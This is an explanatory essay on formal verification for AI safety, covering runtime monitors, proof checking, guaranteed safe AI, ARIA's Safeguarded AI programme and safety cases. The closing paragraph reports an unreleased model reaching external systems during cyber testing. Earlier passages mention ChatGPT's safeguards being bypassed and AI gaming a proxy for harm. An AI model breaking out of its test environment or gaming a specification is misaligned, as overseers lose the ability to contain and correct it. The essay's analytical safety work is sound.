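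This rule prevents a collision for as long as the car drives. If the car has enough room to brake at one check, it will still have enough at the next, whether it takes a permitted action or brakes. The proof works for any network, however large, but it assumes that the brakes perform as stated. On an icy road that halves their effect, the car would need 20 metres to stop instead of 10.

A fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. Braking is safe in the example because nobody is following the car. For SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, needless braking is a violation, so its designers can't assume braking is always an acceptable fallback.

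Fred Schneider showed a more general limit on monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce only "never" properties, which a run breaks at some definite moment. Such a monitor can stop a program that is about to open a safe, but it cannot enforce "eventually answer the request", because the answer may still come at any later time and stopping the program would prevent it. It also cannot enforce confidentiality when that depends on comparing two runs, since it sees only one.

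With a deadline, the requirement becomes "never let more than a fifth of a second pass without an answer". A monitor can detect that the deadline is near, but stopping the program doesn't produce an answer. Runtime assurance therefore adds a fallback that supplies the missing action.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can take about as long as running the program, so a monitor need not be slower than checking the code beforehand. But a monitor gives no advance warning, so it may block a program halfway through an important task.

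### Finding a proof and checking one

A monitor checks one run of a system at a time, while a proof can cover every run. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but once it is fully written out, a computer can check it step by step. Pérez-Acle describes a certificate as "quick to check, possibly endless to find".

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so whoever wants a program accepted can supply the proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that programmers send each program with a proof about it, for instance that it never accesses memory it shouldn't. The recipient runs a small checker and doesn't need to trust the programmer or the tool that found the proof. Programmers have to write programs for which a proof can be found. The method is incomplete, because the recipient rejects safe programs that arrive without a proof.

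Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, works on the same principle. People, search programs or AI models can propose proofs by any method, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks every step. A bug in the search can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass. Users still have to trust the kernel and any extra axioms, and check that the formal statement means what they intended. Independently written checkers for the same proofs can reduce the risk from bugs in the kernel.

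Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as future work for Reluplex, which calculates with rounded numbers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added them to Reluplex's successor, Marabou, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof lists the on/off cases into which the verifier divided the problem. For each case, it gives multipliers that combine the known inequalities into a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do without rounding.

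Such a proof can still be very long. For the first property in the ACAS Xu table, Reluplex split cases about 1.5 million times, and a proof of this form would have to cover roughly that many cases. Checking is therefore fast relative to the length of the proof, but not always relative to the size of the network.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have made it easier to find proofs about programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. The tasks differed between them, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the proof, while Lean usually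 requires more explicit steps. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Writing the specification is difficult too. *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 tasks in Lean that test code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for most tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but proved fewer than 5% of the required statements. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do much better. But even with a valid proof, a program can be faulty if its specification is inadequate. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

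In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many of them, but not all, come with proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers still depend on mathematicians to check those results. They can run Lean's checker on the formal proofs, but someone has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

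Making proofs easier to obtain doesn't make undecidable questions decidable. An AI model combined with a proof checker is still an algorithm, so if the checker is sound, the combination will fail to prove some safe programs safe. No search can certify Pérez-Acle's program, which searches for its own certificate, because no certificate for it exists under the given rules. There is also no computable limit on how long a search may need. If a program could calculate from a statement's length how long its shortest proof could be, it could try every proof up to that length and decide whether the statement has one. No program can decide this for every statement in the usual systems of mathematics.

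AI can still settle individual cases that people could not. If a model proved Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the proof would also show that the program that opens a safe only when it finds a counterexample will never open the safe. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to base AI safety on formal proofs, relies partly on AI making proofs easier to produce.

These gains concern programs that people or models write in order to prove something about them. The author of a sorting program can choose a simple method and state why each loop works, and the proof follows those reasons. Training produces millions of weights but no comparable account of why they work. A model can write a program for multiplying matrices and prove it correct, but that proof would hold even if the network using the program had random weights, so it doesn't show that the network recognises pedestrians.

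A proof about a trained network has to deal with the weights as they are. AI may find better ways to do this for particular networks, but someone would still have to specify which images contain a pedestrian. AI-written proofs are currently more useful for the code around the network, such as a monitor, a fallback or a proof checker.

### Weak verifiers and strong provers

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, instead of checking a written proof. The verifier can't be absolutely certain of the result, but it can make the chance of accepting a false claim extremely small.

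Suppose the prover claims that a logic formula with n variables has no solution. The verifier translates the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every true/false assignment that solves the formula and 0 for every other assignment. The prover is then claiming that the polynomial's values add up to 0 over all 2ⁿ assignments. The *sum-check protocol*, which dates from around 1990, tests this claim, calculating with remainders modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ:

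1. The prover sends a polynomial h in one variable, which should be the sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value h(r), which is a sum over one variable fewer.
3. They repeat this for every variable. At the end no sum remains, and the verifier calculates the last value itself.

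If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. The verifier can check the last claim by calculating the value itself. For 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, the prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

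The claim that no input to a neural network violates its specification is the same kind of claim as "this formula has no solution", and nobody knows of short certificates for all such claims. Interactive proofs make these claims quick to check, but the known provers still need exponential time in the worst case, so interaction helps only if someone has already done the hard computation.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to learned models in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A verifier can estimate a model's error rate from a modest number of test examples. Checking whether the model is nearly as good as the best one in some class is harder, because the verifier would normally have to learn the best one itself. In *PAC verification*, an untrusted prover supplies a model and helps the verifier check that it is nearly as good as the best. With high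 probability, the verifier accepts a model only if its error is close to the lowest possible in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for one class of rules, checking requires far fewer examples than learning. For another class, the verifier needs only random examples, but the prover must choose which inputs to ask about. They also construct a class for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning. All these guarantees concern the average error on one source of examples.

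## From a proved property to safety in the world

A proof about an AI system shows that the system meets its specification if the proof's assumptions about the world are true. A proof checker can verify every step of the reasoning, but it cannot verify that those assumptions are true or that the specification describes what people want.

### What engineers prove about a pedestrian detector

Nobody has a formula for "every image with a pedestrian in it", so engineers usually prove instead that a pedestrian detector's answer stays the same when each pixel of one photograph changes by at most ε.

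This substitute leaves out most of what matters on the road. If the pedestrian moves one step to the side, pixels at the edge of a dark coat may jump from 40 to 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof that allows changes of one or two units does not cover the new image. An unchanged answer can also be wrong. A detector that never reports a pedestrian gives the same answer for every image, so it passes every such check unless the specification also includes the correct answer.

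The substitute specification can also be too strict. Suppose a photograph shows someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, and no pixel differs by more than 10 steps from a photograph of the same road without the person. The image halfway between the two photographs is within 5 steps of each. If the specification requires the correct answer for each photograph to hold under changes of up to 5 steps per pixel, no detector can meet it, because the halfway image would need both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" as answers. Lowering this limit, ε, removes the contradiction but also narrows the guarantee for every other photograph.

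Engineers can instead write a specification for the whole car. "The car never touches a pedestrian while it is moving" is exact once they describe cars and people by position and speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends this approach where nobody can specify what a single component should do. But this moves the difficulty from the specification into the model of the world, because a proof about positions still has to assume something about the image the camera delivers when a person stands 20 metres ahead.

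### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) assume that people will have to defend themselves against AI systems that can break into computers as well as the best human hackers. Such a system will probably find any weakness that testers missed. But however intelligent it is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore accept proofs even from an AI they don't trust, as long as they check the proofs.

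Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify large language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code that comes with its own proof. Computer chips would run only code with such a proof. Drones, laboratory machines and other equipment would contain secure hardware that checks for a proof of compliance before each action. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past all four checks.

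Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches, *guaranteed safe AI*, with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

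"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each part of its framework. A world model near the bottom of the scale is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still.

An important advantage of this division is that people need to understand the world model but not the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to chess, where the rules are far simpler than a program that plays well. They also point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though its developers had evaluated it for months.

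Their engineering example is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models more than it supports formal proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads from approximate models and then add a generous safety margin.

### Five objections and their replies

Critics of these proposals object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not physical machines. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander. Their proofs covered faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or the landing. No car or drone comes with a proof that it will never crash, although a manufacturer could make a lot of money by offering one.

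Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a car's controller takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million. The formula then guarantees a safe hour of driving with a probability of about 96.5%, but it guarantees practically nothing for 1,000 hours. The car may do much better, since a wrong prediction need not cause an accident. Still, guaranteeing the aviation standard of one failure in 10⁹ hours this way would require an ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If engineers had only observations to support that figure, they would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a prediction error, which is as long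 as it would take to test the car itself. A proof therefore helps only if people have better reasons to trust the model than to trust the system. They have such reasons for the laws of motion, but little beyond observation to support a model of how pedestrians behave.

A second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

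Defenders answer that this is the wrong question. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier targets, and a machine that compares each order with a fixed list needs no model of the body. But they also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to reject any design that is not provably safe for humans. The objection holds for these broader goals but not for checking orders against a list, though a list offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on it.

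Even a perfect model needs data about the situation it starts from. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic. They propose inferring the missing facts from observations, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. This works when a rough limit is enough. For example, a proof about braking can cover every road with more than a certain grip, without exact measurements of each one. Nobody knows a comparable limit for how human bodies respond to arbitrary new molecules.

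Critics also doubt that AI will remove these obstacles in time. They expect it to help with proofs, but much less with models, which human experts have worked on for decades. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. So far, the evidence that AI can help is much stronger for proofs, where success rates on some benchmarks have risen quickly. A better theorem prover also cannot replace a slow experiment on how a virus affects people.

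The last objection is that users can't tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still doesn't know whether someone has secretly changed the circuits of the machine on the bench, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is secure hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to detect tampering and erase its secret keys. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme directed by Nora Ammann, treats the problem as open. Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them, and that existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security need further work. The critics have largely won this argument, though the problem they identified is one that engineering could solve.

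### How accurate a model has to be

The two sides disagree most about how much of the world a model has to capture. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to include a set of possible behaviours rather than predict what each person will do. The proof then has to cover every behaviour in the set.

Allowing for more possible behaviour in the environment makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it also forces the system to act more cautiously. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second and can stop in two seconds. If the engineers assume that pedestrians can run at up to 5 metres per second in any direction, anyone within 10 metres of the road ahead could be in front of the car before it stops. To rule out a collision, the car would have to slow down for nearly everyone on the pavement. If the engineers assume that people stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer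 covers a child who runs into the road.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well. This inference is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

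The other disagreement is whether narrow guarantees are enough. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AI, yet their first targets are modest. These include computers that nobody can access without valid credentials, which is fairly easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verified sensors and remote off-switches to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. The critics also support verifying the software of power plants and water systems.

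There is good evidence that systems with narrow proofs can withstand attack. According to Ammann, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, held up against sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Whether such proofs are enough depends on the threat. A verified synthesiser can block one route to a dangerous virus, but only if attackers can't use an unverified machine elsewhere. Nobody has even a narrow specification that covers most misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context.

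### Specifying harm

A general-purpose assistant seems to need a much broader rule, such as "never cause harm". In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification of an ambiguous idea like harm can be complete.

A counting argument makes this plausible. If thirty yes/no facts describe a situation, there are 2^(2³⁰) possible rules for which situations are harmful, and a million bits of text can distinguish only 2^1,000,000 of them. But this doesn't prove it, because people's idea of harm is not an arbitrary rule, and they learned it from a limited number of examples.

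An incomplete specification can also be useful. Suppose engineers prove that a medical pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour. The proof doesn't define harm or rule out the pump giving too little. But if doctors have chosen the limit correctly, it does rule out an overdose from that pump. Young's alternative is to rely on physical limits that hold whatever the software does. For example, the pump's motor could be too slow to exceed the dose.

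Großmann argues that human values aren't a single, fixed target. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, and they know too little about one another's wishes and about the consequences of actions. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar bond, and the same help becomes dangerous. A specification written before the pathogen emerged could not have mentioned it.

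Values also change, and AI may contribute to the change. If people who talk to AI systems every day come to accept more independent behaviour from them, the systems have changed the standard by which people judge them. Deploying a system can also make facts in its world model false. Engineers might measure how often pedestrians step in front of cars and use that rate as an assumption in a proof. Once people learn that the new cars always brake, they may step out more often, and the assumption would no longer hold.

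Neither Young nor Großmann shows that proving a particular specification is impossible. Some demands do contradict one another, as several fairness requirements do when groups have different base rates, so people have to decide which to give up. When a target changes, the old proof remains valid but no longer covers what people want. For example, a proof that a car brakes for pedestrians in daylight would remain valid after US regulators required braking in the dark, but it would not cover the new requirement. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow tasks, for instance by restricting an agent to approved actions, but concludes that safety requires continuing work rather than a one-time solution.

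Revising a specification after each failure works well for a spam filter, because a lost message does little damage, but not for a system whose first failure could release a pathogen. It is also harder when a capable AI searches for ways to follow a rule's wording without serving its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. They conclude that the specification may have to be highly accurate for systems that plan well. Young's and Großmann's arguments are strongest in this case.

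### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple designed it to test the ideas in his paper. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would produce systems with mathematical safety guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

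The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled an £18 million strand for developing the necessary machine learning because AI was improving faster than he had expected, and he thought most of the capabilities would soon exist anyway. The money went into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

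ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's overview of the programme, rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about what attackers can do. A separate team will attack each finished system. This is a sensible way to test whether the proofs make the software secure in practice, because a successful attack on a system with a valid proof would reveal either a false assumption or a property that nobody thought to specify. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists first-round awards of £2.5–3.5 million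 for each building team and £2–3 million for the attackers. ARIA has yet to announce the winners.

Results on physical systems are still preliminary. One team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing products with industrial partners. The programme ends in 2027. ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try to produce guarantees about physical systems, so the programme's change of course doesn't show that they are out of reach. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question that divides Dalrymple from his critics. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

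### Safety cases

For most AI systems, nobody can state everything that matters as a theorem, but developers can still make a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI models as new.

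A much simplified safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, might claim that the car rarely fails to brake for a pedestrian on the roads it is allowed to use. Four things would each support a different part of that claim: a proof about the time-to-collision code, the detector's results on test images, the braking simulations, and the restriction to certain roads and daylight.

A reviewer can challenge each part separately, for instance by objecting that the test images show only three human figures. This is the main advantage over a single score. But no program can check the whole argument as it would check a proof, because someone has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Doubts also add up, so if a case depends on five assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true may be as low as 75%.

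One false assumption can undo the argument. When developers test AI models for dangerous hacking skills, they assume the models can't reach real systems from inside the test. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A proof that the model could do no damage within the test environment would not have covered those systems. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments more strictly and tightening limits on their network access and its models' permissions.
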